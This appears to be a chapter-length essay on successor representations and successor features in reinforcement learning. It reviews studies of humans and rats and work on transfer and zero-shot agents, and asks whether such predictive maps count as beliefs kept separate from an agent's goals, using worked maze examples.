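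Giallanza and colleagues offer another explanation, in which people rely on episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Each time their model encounters an item, it stores a new row in memory containing the item, its context and the outcome. The context is a running blend of recent items and recalled contexts. To predict the outcome for an item, the model compares the item and its current context with every stored row and averages the stored outcomes, weighted by similarity. Similarly, a diner might guess how much she will like a dish by recalling similar dishes in similar restaurants.

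The simulations reproduce the pattern that people showed after reward and transition changes. The model never overwrites its old rows, so memories from before a change compete with memories from after it unless the context distinguishes them. This could explain why people adjust only partially. The same mechanism also accounts for findings on how people divide experience into events and learn categories, which a successor map was not designed to explain.

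This model fits poorly with the division into map and weights, because it keeps no discounted totals and no vector of reward weights. It stores each item in the same row as whatever the item led to, including its reward. The model can still be said to have beliefs about its past, but no separate part of it could hold its goals. Both this account and the hybrid of planning and a successor map fit the evidence from the two revaluation conditions, so that evidence does not decide between them.

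### Drinkers in a virtual bar

Research on addiction gives another reason to look for successor maps, since they produce behaviour that is habitual in some respects and flexible in others. Musial and colleagues tested 520 people online, half of them low-risk and half high-risk drinkers according to a standard questionnaire. Each person did the task in either a virtual bar, where they collected up to three glasses of their preferred drink at a time, or a virtual apartment, where they collected up to €45 in cash.

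Each condition used a new environment with ten states in five stages and four paths. People had 24 learning trials, and the first four covered each path once. They then had nine trials that began partway through, where they could discover the change. Finally, they made five choices from the start, and each trial ended before they could see whether they had chosen well. A person passed a condition by switching to the path that was now best.

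The five conditions were a control, the three tests from the castle task and a new test called goal-state revaluation, in which a large reward appears in a state that had held none but lay on a path to a small reward. A full successor map includes that state because people have passed through it. The addiction model of Shimomura and colleagues uses a reduced map that omits the state, because it keeps entries only for places that used to hold reward. People who passed reward revaluation but failed goal-state revaluation would therefore seem to be using the reduced map.

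Several of the predictions that Musial and colleagues registered in advance failed. High-risk drinkers did not rely on a successor map more than low-risk drinkers did, in the bar or elsewhere. In the bar, both groups seemed to rely less on a predictive map and more on stored values. However, people collected different things in the bar and the apartment, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the surroundings from the effect of the drinks.

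People's behavior outside the bar fits best with a map made by wandering at random, possibly with some places left out, rather than a map of each person's own habits. In the example maze, a random map predicts 0.45 visits each to the places behind X and Y, and 0.9 to the place behind Z. In the policy test, it gives left a value of 0.675 and right 0.54, so the agent turns left and passes. In the reward test, it gives left only 0.45, because random wandering takes X only half the time, and the agent fails. A random map can therefore reverse the usual result, and whether the agent passes depends on the size of the rewards as well as the type of change.

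That makes it harder to infer a strategy from a list of passes and failures, and so does discounting. In the task that Musial and colleagues simulated, an ordinary successor learner showed its characteristic pattern only when it discounted the future steeply. With mild discounting it failed every type of revaluation, much like a learner with finished values. The researchers had also set out to rule out a planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions, but they could not.

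If people use a random map, that map is easier to count as a belief, as with Piray and Daw's default representation. The results don't show whether people make it by wandering, by assuming that they wander, or by learning from the first trials, when the experimenters sent them down every path.

### Maps learned before any reward

Latent learning is the oldest evidence that animals store information about the world apart from any reward in it. In experiments by Blodgett and by Tolman, rats explored a maze for several days without finding food at the end, and kept making as many wrong turns. When food appeared in the goal box, 3 to 11 days after they began, they quickly made fewer mistakes. They soon outperformed rats that had found food there from the beginning.

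However, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) point out in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* that how the rats explored matters. Karn and Munn ended one group's trials when the rats reached the empty place where food would later be. They let another group explore for the same length of time, then removed the rats from wherever they were. Once food arrived, the first group learned fastest. The second group learned more slowly, but still faster than rats that had never explored.

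Sutherland and Linggard found something similar in a water maze, where rats swim to a hidden platform. Rats that had already encountered the platform in its correct position found it much faster than the others. Rats that had encountered it in the wrong position were at first slower than rats with no experience of the pool, but soon overtook them after learning the correct position. Their earlier experience had misled them about where to go but taught them something useful about the pool.

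Menezes and colleagues model these results with a neural network that learns successor features, either from a one-hot code for each place or from images of it. Their agents had 50 trials of exploration without reward, followed by 50 trials with a reward of 5 at the goal. Depending on the simulation, each exploration trial ended at the future goal, at a wrong location or after a fixed number of steps. Agents whose trials had ended at the goal learned to reach the reward faster than agents that had explored at random, explored towards the wrong place or not explored at all. The differences came from the maps the agents had learned. One-way doors, which kept agents from turning back, also made exploration more useful, especially when the agents had few steps in which to reach the goal.

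When a trial ended at a particular place, the simulated agent replayed extra steps in which it stayed there, to imitate the minutes that a rat spends confined in the goal cage. These steps raise the number of visits to that place in the map, so some of the advantage of ending there may come from the confinement rather than from the path that led there. An earlier model by Scleidorovich and colleagues, which uses replay to strengthen links towards the goal, reproduced the advantage of ending at the goal but showed no latent learning when trials had no fixed end point.

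A successor map depends on how the agent behaved while learning it, and in the maze examples that behaviour depended on what the agent wanted. In Menezes and colleagues' exploration trials there is no reward, so the agent's weights can't favour any place, and the experimenter decides where a trial stops. The maps still differ because the agents' experience differs. A map can therefore depend on behaviour without reflecting what the agent wants. Similarly, someone who knows only the main road into a town has a partial belief about the town, even if a bus driver chose the road for her.

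It is harder to be sure that the rats wanted nothing while they explored. Being lifted out of a maze may be a relief to a rat, and reaching the platform in a pool certainly is, since it ends the swim. Rats that were always lifted out of the maze at the same spot may have come to like that spot as well as expect it. If so, the advantage in Karn and Munn's experiment would come partly from the weights, and comparing the groups would no longer isolate what the rats had learned about the maze.

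## Transfer to new rewards

A revaluation test changes the rewards once. Free recombination requires more, since the same map should yield the right choice for any weights. Engineers study a version of this requirement called transfer. The agent stays in one environment while the rewards keep changing, and it should use what it learned under the old rewards to do well under the new ones. Barreto and colleagues set a strict standard for transfer: training on additional tasks should never make an agent do worse on any task.

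The maze agent with one stored map falls short, since it took the poorer turn when it came to want only water.

### Choosing among several stored policies

The remedy that Barreto and colleagues propose is to keep a separate map for each policy the agent has learned. Ordinary policy improvement, a classic result in the field, takes the values of one policy, picks the best-looking action in every state, and yields a policy at least as good as the first. Generalised policy improvement does the same with several policies at once:

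1. The agent multiplies every stored map by its new weights, which gives the value of each action under each old policy.
2. For each action, it keeps the highest of these values.
3. It takes the action whose highest value is largest, and repeats the procedure in the next state.

In symbols, where i runs over the stored policies,

π(s) = the action a with the largest value of maxᵢ [ ψπᵢ(s, a)·w ]

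Suppose the maze agent once trained with weights of (0, 1) as well as (1, 0), and kept both maps. As a water-seeker it learned to go left and then through Y, so that map predicts (0, 0.9) for going left. With weights of (0, 1) the agent now computes:

| First move | Value under the food-seeking policy | Value under the water-seeking policy | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

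The agent goes into the left-hand room, where it compares 0 for X with 1 for Y and takes Y. Together the two maps cover all three routes through the maze, so the agent also chooses correctly for every other pair of weights.

The two maps are consistent if each describes what would happen when the agent behaves in a certain way. Generalised policy improvement relies on this conditional reading. As forecasts, the maps contradict each other, because one predicts food and no water on the left and the other predicts water and no food. The man who stayed at home because his evenings always ended at the casino treated his old habit as a fixed fact about himself. If he also remembered evenings at the theatre, he could treat the casino and the theatre as two places he might go.

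Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as every stored one, from every state. When the agent picks an action, it relies on a value that some stored policy would deliver. At the next state, it can continue with that policy or find an action with a higher value, so the total it can count on never falls. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, errors of up to 0.05 weaken it by 1, which is more than the value of the trip to the food.

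Overestimates do more harm than underestimates. The agent chooses the action with the highest value that any of its maps gives, so a map that overrates an action can override others that rate it correctly, whereas a map that underrates an action does no harm as long as another is accurate. The result resembles wishful thinking, and the agent's weights help determine which of its mistakes it acts on. Barreto and colleagues address this by continuing to correct whichever map determined the last choice.

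The new policy can be better than any of the old ones. Suppose the left-hand room has a third door, W, with 0.7 units each of food and water behind it. Neither the food-seeking nor the water-seeking policy chooses W, though the agent has tried it. With weights of (1, 0.45), the food map values going left at 0.9, and going right is worth 0.783, so the agent goes left. There it values X at 1, Y at 0.45 and W at 1.015, and it takes W. The trip is worth 0.9135 from the start, slightly more than the 0.9 that the food-seeking policy would have earned. The food map predicted 0.9 discounted units of food and no water, whereas the agent got 0.63 of each, but 0.9 was still a correct lower bound on the value of going left.

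With weights of (1, 1), the same agent turns right, because left is worth 0.9 under both maps and right is worth 1.08. But the best trip is left and then through W, worth 1.26. The agent's predictions for each door are correct, but it has no map of what would happen if it went left and then took W, because its old goals have limited which futures it can consider.

### How the loss depends on the change in ends

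Barreto and colleagues also bound how much the agent can lose compared with the best policy for its new weights:

Q*(s, a) − Qπ(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φmax × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Here Q* is the value under the best policy, and Qπ is the value under the policy the agent has put together. φmax is the length of the longest feature vector, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and the weights for which the agent learned its jth policy. The minimum picks out the closest old weights. The bound is zero if the agent's maps are accurate and it has already trained on the new weights, and it grows in proportion to the distance between the new weights and the closest old ones. The theorem makes precise the idea that someone who has pursued similar goals before should manage a new one well.

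When an agent's goals change a lot, the theorem gives almost no information about how much it will lose by reusing old policies. In the maze with door W, φmax is 1 and the new weights (1, 1) are at a distance of 1 from both sets of old weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1). With γ at 0.9, the bound on the loss is 20, although the best trip is worth only 1.26 and the actual loss was 0.18. For the bound to be as low as 0.18, some old weights would have to be within 0.009 of the new ones.

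The distance also doesn't always show whether the agent's choices change. Doubling the weight on food, from (1, 0) to (2, 0), moves the weights by 1 without changing any choice. But in the left-hand room, raising the weight on water from 0.42 to 0.44 while food stays at 1 makes W better than X. The agent's choices depend on which policies are best, and the weights show this only indirectly.

One response is to train more policies, on weights spread so evenly that any new weights lie close to some old ones. The theorem then covers every task. Barreto and colleagues compare this to building a library of skills. For two features with weights between 0 and 1, a grid that puts every possible pair of weights within 0.1 of a stored pair needs 64 policies. For ten features, a grid with the same maximum distance needs about a trillion.

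The maze needs far fewer maps. A third map, learned with weights of (1, 1), predicts (0.63, 0.63) for going left. Adding it lets the agent choose correctly for every positive pair of weights, because only three routes can be best. An agent can therefore pursue an unlimited range of goals with a few maps if the world offers only a few worthwhile ways to act.

### Collecting objects and reaching for targets

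Barreto and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments, using learning programs that are now old. In the first, an agent moved through four connected rooms, from a start in one to a goal in the farthest, and could pick up 12 objects of three classes on the way. The goal always gave a reward of 1. The reward for each class was a random number between −1 and 1, which the experimenters redrew every 20,000 steps, so a class worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. There were 250 tasks, or 5 million steps in all.

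The agent learned new successor features for each task and kept all the old ones. Barreto and colleagues compared it with a standard agent that learned values directly and started afresh on every task, and with a method that reused old policies to guide exploration. The policy-reuse method earned about twice the average return of the standard agent, and the agent with successor features earned more than twice the return of the policy-reuse method. This held whether the researchers supplied features that fitted the rewards exactly or the agent learned its own from the first 20 tasks.

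This is good evidence that old maps help with new goals, but it only partly tests free recombination. The agent kept learning throughout each task, so its score combines how well the old maps worked at first with how fast it improved on them. The experimenters also told the agent each time the task changed.

In the second experiment, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach a target, and the agent could train on only 4 of 12 targets. Barreto and colleagues compared it with a standard deep-learning agent trained on each target separately. The successor-feature agent quickly came close to the best possible return on its training targets. While it was learning one target, it also improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on.

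The researchers helped the agent by making its 12 features the negative distances to the 12 targets, so it had been predicting its distance from the test targets all along, without earning any reward for approaching them. An agent whose features covered only the four training targets would have had no direct way to represent the other eight as goals. Each target's weights were a one-hot vector, with a 1 for that target and 0 elsewhere, so any two targets' weight vectors were √2 apart. The theorem therefore gives the same guarantee for a test target next to a training target as for one far away, although transfer to the nearby one must be much easier.

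*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) reports that, in small grid worlds, stored successor features gave an agent a head start on a new reward but were tied to the policy under which it had learned them. When the new reward called for a different best policy, the agent had to learn the features again. The single map in the maze has the same weakness. Storing more maps reduces the problem to the extent that one of them belongs to a policy that suits the new reward.

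### People who reuse old solutions

Generalised policy improvement makes a distinctive prediction about people. When food and water become equally valuable, someone who only reconsiders old solutions will turn right because of the new values, not from habit, whereas someone who plans with a full model of the maze will find the route through W.

Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, gave people a two-step task whose outcomes had several features, and changed how much each feature was worth. They compared people's choices with four models: one that reuses old policies, one that learns a single value function across tasks, one that plans, and one that learns finished values. In three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, people who learned the task behaved most like the model that reuses policies. Those who never learned the task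 had no good policies to reuse.

In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (2025), Hall-McMaster and colleagues had 38 people learn the best solutions to a set of training tasks and then gave them new tasks during fMRI scans. Participants reused the old solutions selectively, depending on the rewards in the new task. Neither blind repetition nor planning with a complete model accounted for their choices. Activity in visual and prefrontal cortex corresponded to the solutions that generalised policy improvement would select. Participants with more of this activity in visual areas reused solutions more.

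These studies are better evidence that people store old policies than that they use successor features, since a person could instead keep a list of good solutions and work out what each would now earn by imagining it step by step. Still, they show that a person can know every fact about a task, acquire a new goal, and then consider only ways of acting that served earlier goals. This is compatible with Hume's picture, because reason may search a short list first when looking for means.

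### Maps that take the weights as input

A growing library of maps is awkward, and each map knows nothing about the others. Universal successor features, which Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2019, replace the library with one network that takes the weights as an extra input. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, the method exploits the fact that each set of weights has its own best policy, so the weights can serve as that policy's label:

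π_w(s) = the action a with the largest value of ψ(s, a, w)·w

Here ψ(s, a, w) predicts the features the agent will meet if it takes action a and then acts optimally for w. In the maze with door W, the network's output for going left should be (0.9, 0) when w is (1, 0), (0, 0.9) when w is (0, 1), and (0.63, 0.63) when w is (1, 1). The training program repeatedly picks random weights and applies the usual learning rule for successor features, choosing the next action to suit those weights. After training on enough weights, the network can estimate successor features for weights in between.

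The weights now select which prediction the agent uses and also set the value of each feature. One can separate these two roles by giving the network (1, 0) as input and multiplying its output by (0, 1). The result for going left is 0, the value of a food-seeker's trip to someone who wants water. The maze agent with one map made this calculation when it should have predicted what a water-seeker's trip would bring.

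I think it is better to treat the whole function ψ as the belief, since it predicts what would happen under each of many ways of acting. When the agent's ends change, it uses a different part of ψ, but ψ stays the same, just as a railway timetable doesn't change when a traveller picks a new destination and looks at a different line. On another reading, the belief is only the predictions the agent is using. A change in the weights would then change the belief without any news about the maze, which would break separate revision.

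Forward-backward representations, from work by Touati and Ollivier in 2021, go further and dispense with a fixed list of features. They start from the successor table M, which counts discounted visits to every place, and approximate it as the product of two learned lists of numbers:

Mπ(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

F describes where the agent is heading from s if it takes action a and then follows the policy labelled z. B describes the place s′ as a destination, and ρ(s′) is how common that place is in the training data. The value of an action is the sum of visits times rewards, so B and the rewards can be gathered into one vector:

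Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·[ Σ ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′) ] = F(s, a, z)·z

The sum in brackets is the average of B times the reward over the data. The method uses this average as z, the label of the policy, and the agent then takes the action with the largest F·z.

If B has a separate entry for every place, z is a rescaled list of rewards and F is a rescaled row of M. In practice B is much shorter, so places have to share entries. With food and water as its only features, the maze agent could not express a dislike of the cold behind Z, but a forward-backward agent with one entry for each of the three original end places could. With only two entries, the forward-backward agent could still turn any reward into a z, but its table of visits would contain errors. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, a fixed list of features leaves an error in the reward,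 and the forward-backward method moves that error into the map.

The test of transfer uses a grid of four rooms with 104 squares, which is small enough to compute every error exactly. Stored maps with generalised policy improvement gave accurate predictions for each policy but lost value when no stored policy suited the task. Universal successor features avoided that loss but predicted less accurately, because one network had to cover all the weights. Most of the forward-backward method's loss came from its compressed table. The three methods had similar total errors, and none was clearly best.

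### Zero-shot results

Many zero-shot agents use maps of this kind. After such an agent fits its weights to a new reward, it may do no further training or planning, so its performance depends on its earlier training.

The choice of practice tasks makes a large difference in current work. Most methods pick the practice weights uniformly from all directions in the feature space. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* argues that this wastes most of the training. Suppose an agent's behaviour can affect only two features, each with a variance of 1 across policies. If those are the only features, the rewards of different policies under random weights have an average variance of 1. With 50 features in total, the average variance falls to 0.04, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.002. Almost all random weights then reward things the agent can't influence, so every policy scores about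 the same and the agent has little to learn from.

The proposed method gets its practice weights by cutting recorded behaviour into pieces of random length, adding up the discounted features in each piece, and using the direction of the total as a set of weights. The researchers trained agents in simulated bodies (a two-legged cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot) on tasks such as running, jumping and flipping. They gave each agent the rewards of 5,120 random states to fit its weights. Changing only the choice of practice weights raised scores by 20% on average. The new method did better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as well in the other two.

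With uniformly chosen weights, performance fell quickly above 100 features and came close to failure on the cheetah and walker at 750 and 1,000 features. Performance stayed fairly steady with weights taken from behaviour. Mixing uniform weights back in generally made the agents worse, except on the four-legged robot, where the two methods had already performed similarly.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of how well such agents adapt when both the reward and the environment change. In a coloured grid, zero-shot agents adapted to rewards they had never seen as long as the layout stayed the same, but their performance collapsed when the training data included several layouts. A simulated humanoid robot had a milder version of the problem. When trained without changes in wind and gravity, it tracked human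 movements with a joint-position error of 117.2. Training across many strengths of wind and gravity raised the error to 132.7, because the robot learned a compromise between conditions it couldn't tell apart. Adding a component that inferred the current conditions from recent experience reduced the error to 121.5.

These are failures of belief. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't predict well for any goal, whatever weights it uses. Grigsby and colleagues tested changes of goal with a simulated walker, which they trained in 10,000 variations of its body and surroundings with a reward only for walking. The agent can choose its actions using either values learned with the walking reward or successor features trained without it. The learned values worked better for walking. When the task changed to walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch, the agent failed to follow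 the new reward using the learned values, but improved over successive attempts using the successor features.

On tabletop tasks for a robot arm, the same agent succeeded on its 45 training tasks but failed on five held-out ones with both ways of choosing. It could still learn from reward to move its gripper to a hidden target in all 50 settings, when the target was a position it had visited while exploring. It had thus learned enough about moving to reach a new goal through familiar movements, but not enough to carry out a manipulation it had never mastered.

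An agent with a good set of policies may still use the wrong one. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* cites recent findings that the vector z fitted to a new reward can select a poor policy even when the network contains a better one. Its method starts from the fitted z and searches nearby for a vector that should earn more reward, with a penalty for moving far or for relying on behaviour that is rare in the data. Tu and colleagues also found that describing a reward well doesn't ensure that the agent earns it.

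*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* deliberately separates the two roles. When its agent doesn't yet know the reward, it tries vectors z whose policies would take it to features it is uncertain about, and updates its estimate of the reward after every step. On a 9 × 9 grid, the agent can explore with no estimate of the reward at all. It then acts temporarily as if it wanted something in order to find out what is rewarded, so z isn't what it wants in any ordinary sense.

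### Training on made-up ends

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* classifies most zero-shot agents as only "pseudo reward-free", although engineers often describe them as trained without reward. It defines a method as reward-free if the agent learns its predictions for given policies without any reward signal. Universal successor features and forward-backward representations don't qualify, because their training repeatedly draws random rewards and teaches the agent how to pursue them. These rewards count even though they carry no information about the later task. Of the 16 methods the framework lists, 13 are pseudo reward-free.

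The imbalance arises because an agent can give the best policy for a new reward without a search only if its policies are labelled by the rewards they suit, and it can learn those labels only by practising on rewards. A reward-free method with a guarantee has to search through its policies when the reward arrives. One recent method discussed in the framework seems to be an exception, since it learns a single map of whatever policy collected the data and then picks actions immediately. It can perform well but has no guarantee, for the same reason that the maze agent with one map went wrong.

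Under the framework, stored successor features with generalised policy improvement are a reward-free method, because the agent can learn a fixed policy's successor features without reward. In the experiments of Barreto and colleagues, however, the agent had learned the stored policies to earn particular rewards. Its goals therefore determined which policies it had predictions for, though not the predictions for any given policy.

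Practice on made-up goals need not make the map less of a belief. A cartographer might learn an area by setting herself errands, such as getting from the mill to the church or from the church to the river. She wants none of these things, and the knowledge she gains is about the area. A universal map that was accurate for every set of weights would be neutral in the same way, because its predictions for a water-seeker would be true whatever the agent wanted.

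Real networks have limited capacity and data, so the practice tasks determine where they are accurate. If nobody sends the cartographer to the quarry, her map of it will be poor. According to the framework, universal and forward-backward maps become less accurate for rewards unlike those in training. The 20% gain from choosing different practice weights is direct evidence of the same dependence. Grigsby and colleagues point out that another common method, which draws practice weights from the features of recently visited states, implicitly assumes that later tasks will be to reach particular states.

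Even a uniform choice of weights is biased, because it treats all directions in the feature space alike, including the many that no behaviour can affect. Weights taken from recorded behaviour avoid that waste, but they give little practice in behaviour that is possible but rare in the recordings. This emphasis on recorded behaviour probably explains part of the reported gain, since the test tasks were ordinary kinds of movement that were likely to resemble the recordings. In both cases the bias comes from the designer, so although it gives the map more information about some ends than others, it doesn't show that the map contains the agent's own desires.

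A common shortcut in training is more damaging. An agent with weights w needs only the number ψ(s, a, w)·w to choose an action, and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* describes a learning rule that corrects only this number. In the maze, if the weights are (1, 0), the rule would not correct a prediction of (0.9, 5) for going left, because water has zero weight. The agent would choose correctly, but its prediction about water would be badly wrong. Generalised policy improvement requires using the predictions learned for seeking food to evaluate a trip for water, and that evaluation would be badly wrong too. Under this rule, ψ is corrected only where errors change the predicted value of what the agent is supposed to want, so it is a poor candidate for a belief about anything else.

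One method on the framework's list comes closer to a neutral map. The proto successor measure, from Agarwal and colleagues in 2025, uses the fact that the maps of all policies can be written as one fixed part plus adjustable amounts of other fixed parts. In the original maze, let p be the probability that the agent takes X in the left-hand room. Then for any policy

ψ(left) = (0, 0.9) + p × (0.9, −0.9)

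The two vectors describe the maze, and only p depends on how the agent behaves. When the weights are (0, 1), left is worth 0.9 − 0.9p, so the agent sets p to 0 and goes through Y. When the weights are (1, 0), it sets p to 1. It can't set p below 0 or above 1, because it would then predict a negative amount of food or water.

This map does not depend on the agent's past goals and works for every set of weights, but the agent must work out the best p whenever its weights change. This is trivial for one choice between two doors, but ten successive rooms with three doors each have 59,049 routes. The method therefore finds the adjustable amounts by optimisation, the kind of search that zero-shot training on made-up goals avoids. It also has to estimate the fixed parts from recorded behaviour, so it provides little information about doors that nobody has opened. It is reward-free only when the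 agent chooses among a fixed set of actions. With continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm, it becomes a way of learning features for a universal map, which again requires practice on made-up goals.

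## Learned features that carry evaluative content

Every map so far has predicted food and water because the example supplied those two features. An agent without a designer has to learn its features, and it can only value outcomes that those features describe. Suppose the maze agent learned its features while only food brought reward. The agent then needs only one number per place: 1 behind X, 0 behind Y and 0.6 behind Z. With a weight of 1 on that number, it predicts every reward exactly.

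Suppose the agent now wants food and water equally, so X and Y are worth 1 each and Z is worth 1.2. It should turn right, towards Z. But it has only one weight, which multiplies feature values of 1 for X, 0 for Y and 0.6 for Z. A positive weight ranks X first, a negative weight ranks Y first, and a weight of zero ranks all three equally. No weight ranks Z first, because 0.6 lies between 0 and 1. With two features, Z is at (0.6, 0.6), beyond the line joining X at (1, 0) and Y at (0, 1), so some weights do rank it first.

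Experience doesn't help much. When the agent goes through X, it expects a reward of 1 and gets 1. When it goes through Y, it expects 0 and gets 1, but the learning rule multiplies the error by the feature, which is 0 there, so the weight doesn't change. Fitting the weight to all three places by least squares gives 1.26, and the agent still goes to X. Storing more policies doesn't help either, because every stored map predicts the same single number.

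None of the agent's predictions is false. It predicts how much food each route leads to but has no feature for water. It can still formally satisfy free recombination. If it has a second map, learned while avoiding food, it chooses correctly for every weight its one feature can have. Free recombination covers only the ends that weights on an agent's features can express, so an agent with few enough features can meet the condition because most ends are left out.

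### Kinds of reward

Food and water are evaluative features of a maze, because they are included only because a body can need them. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) models animal learning with such features. It treats reward as a sum of kinds of reward, each multiplied by the animal's current drive for it, so that food counts for more when the animal is hungry. The model learns a separate value function for each kind and adds these up, weighted by the current drives. These are successor features under other names, with kinds of reward rᵢ as φ, drives mᵢ as w and the separate value functions Vᵢ as ψ. The value functions need much less storage than a successor table. For a 6 × 6 grid with three kinds of reward, the table has 36 × 36 = 1,296 entries and the three value functions have 108 in total.

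The model accounts for an experiment in which rats learned that one lever went with sweet juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. When the experimenters put the rats in a state that mimics salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, they approached the salt lever at once. A learner that stored only an overall value for each lever would have avoided the salt lever until it tasted the salt water and found it pleasant. In the model, the rats already have a separate prediction for salt, and only the drive changes.

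When an animal's drive for salt is zero, predicting salt adds nothing to any value, so the prediction is not itself a desire. But the choice of what to predict reflects what the animal might want. Millidge and colleagues assume that the relevant brain system represents the kinds of reward that matter most for survival. An animal built this way would predict food, water and salt, and ignore anything that no bodily state could make valuable.

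The drives also seem to affect learning. Fish that first met a stimulus when hungry later chose it much more often than fish that first met it when full, although the alternative was equally palatable. To capture such results, Millidge and colleagues multiply each prediction error by the current drive, with x for the present place and x′ for the next:

error used for learning = mᵢ × (rᵢ(x) + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x))

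A maze agent with this rule that explored while hungry but not thirsty would learn nothing about water. Its prediction for going right would be (0.54, 0) instead of (0.54, 0.54). If it then became thirsty, with weights of (1, 0.9), it would value left at 0.9 and right at 0.54 and wrongly turn left, whereas the agent with the full map turned right. If it had explored with a slight thirst of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, ten visits to Z would have raised its estimate of the water there to only 0.24 instead of the correct 0.6.

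Separate content clearly fails here, because what the agent wanted while learning determines how accurate its map is. The rule also fits the salt experiment poorly, because it implies that rats with zero drive for salt would have learned nothing about it. An account that covers both findings has to let animals learn something about outcomes they don't need.

There is little evidence so far that brains keep different kinds of reward apart. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. All 19 responded more strongly the more the monkey valued the coming reward. In seven of them, the strength of this effect also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced as many such neurons. Most neurons mixed the two kinds in different proportions. If the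 result holds up in more animals, the signal that teaches the map would carry information in the same cells about both what is coming and how much the animal values it.

### Rewards of earlier tasks

An agent that has already learned several tasks can use their rewards as its features. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) show that if each old reward is a weighted sum of some hidden features, and there are as many independent tasks as features, then one can solve for the features in terms of the rewards. Any new reward that is a weighted sum of the features is then also a weighted sum of the old rewards.

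Suppose the maze agent once had to find food and once had to find food and water in equal measure. Its features are the rewards from those two tasks:

| Features | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food alone | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Food, water | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Reward when seeking food, reward when seeking both | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1.2) |

Neither of the agent's features in the last row is water. But if the agent comes to want only water, weights of (−1, 1) subtract the first reward from the second and give 0, 1 and 0.6, the correct amounts of water. Features that record how good something was for an old purpose can thus serve an unforeseen purpose, as long as the old purposes differed in the right way. An agent whose only earlier task was finding food has just one feature and can't do this.

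When each learned feature is the reward for one task, the successor features are ordinary values. The entry for policy i and task j is how much reward the agent would earn on task j if it behaved as it did for task i. The predictive map then contains only predictions about how well things would go by some standard. These predictions are still belief-like, and the agent corrects them in the usual way. It can make them without sharing the standard, just as a host can predict how much a vegetarian guest will enjoy each restaurant in town without being a vegetarian herself.

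Barreto and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated room that the agent saw only through first-person images. The room held five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and whenever the agent picked one up, another of the same type appeared elsewhere. The agent first learned four base tasks, each with a reward of 1 for one type of object and 0 for the rest. On new tasks, it only had to fit its weights to the rewards and choose among its stored policies, and it performed well almost instantly. It also did well on tasks that penalised some objects, though it had never experienced a negative reward. Agents that learned the new tasks by trial and error caught up with it on some and eventually overtook it on a few. A version that also learned a specialised policy for each new task beat the others on almost all of them.

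These features started out as goals, but in a room with televisions they are hard to tell from descriptions. A reward of 1 for each television and 0 for everything else is also a count of the televisions. The training history doesn't settle whether a feature is evaluative, because the same numbers can serve as both a reward and a description.

In a further experiment, the agent's base tasks did not separate hats from balloons. One task rewarded both equally, and another rewarded televisions and balls, which two other tasks already rewarded separately. The agent therefore could not represent a liking for hats together with a dislike of balloons. This milder form of the one-feature problem hurt performance on some tasks but generally made little difference. The same paper extends the earlier bound on what an agent can lose by reusing old policies. The added term is the largest gap between the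 true reward and a nearby reward that the features can express, which explains why the damage should grow gradually. Like the earlier bound, the extended one is far too loose to be useful in the maze.

The paper also points out that the stored behaviour can be useless even when the features are adequate. If each of the four base tasks had punished one type of object instead of rewarding it, the features could still have expressed exactly the same rewards. But standing still would have been the best policy for all four tasks, and an agent that knows only how to stand still has nothing to reuse when a new task rewards collecting balloons.

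### Features trained to predict reward

When no one supplies features or a set of earlier tasks, a neural network can learn features from raw images. Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, published an early design of this kind. One part of their network turns an image into a feature vector φ. The training adjusts φ to reduce the sum of two errors:

(reward − φ·w)² + (reconstructed image − actual image)²

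A separate part of the network learns the successor features, and the training keeps its errors from altering φ.

If the network were trained on the first error alone, the single food feature would be a perfect solution in the maze. It predicts every reward, so training would not push the network to distinguish the water behind Y from an empty room. Kulkarni and colleagues added the second error because they wanted features that distinguish states as well as predict reward, and because rewards can be too rare to teach the network much. Training the network to reconstruct the room behind Y puts some pressure on it to encode the glass of water there.

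The system learned about as well as a standard deep-learning agent of its time. To test whether it could adapt to a new reward, Kulkarni and colleagues trained it to reach a goal in a small maze for a reward of 1, then raised the reward to 3 and retrained only the weights. The estimated value at the starting corner moved to its new level. This is good evidence that the two stores work separately, but little evidence about how the system handles new ends, since the goal was the same before and after. The one-feature agent in the example maze would pass a similar test, because a reward of 3 for food would only change its weight from 1 to 3.

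Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of representation by what they preserve. A value-predictive representation retains enough information to predict the values of one policy, while a reward-predictive representation retains enough to predict the expected rewards after any sequence of actions.

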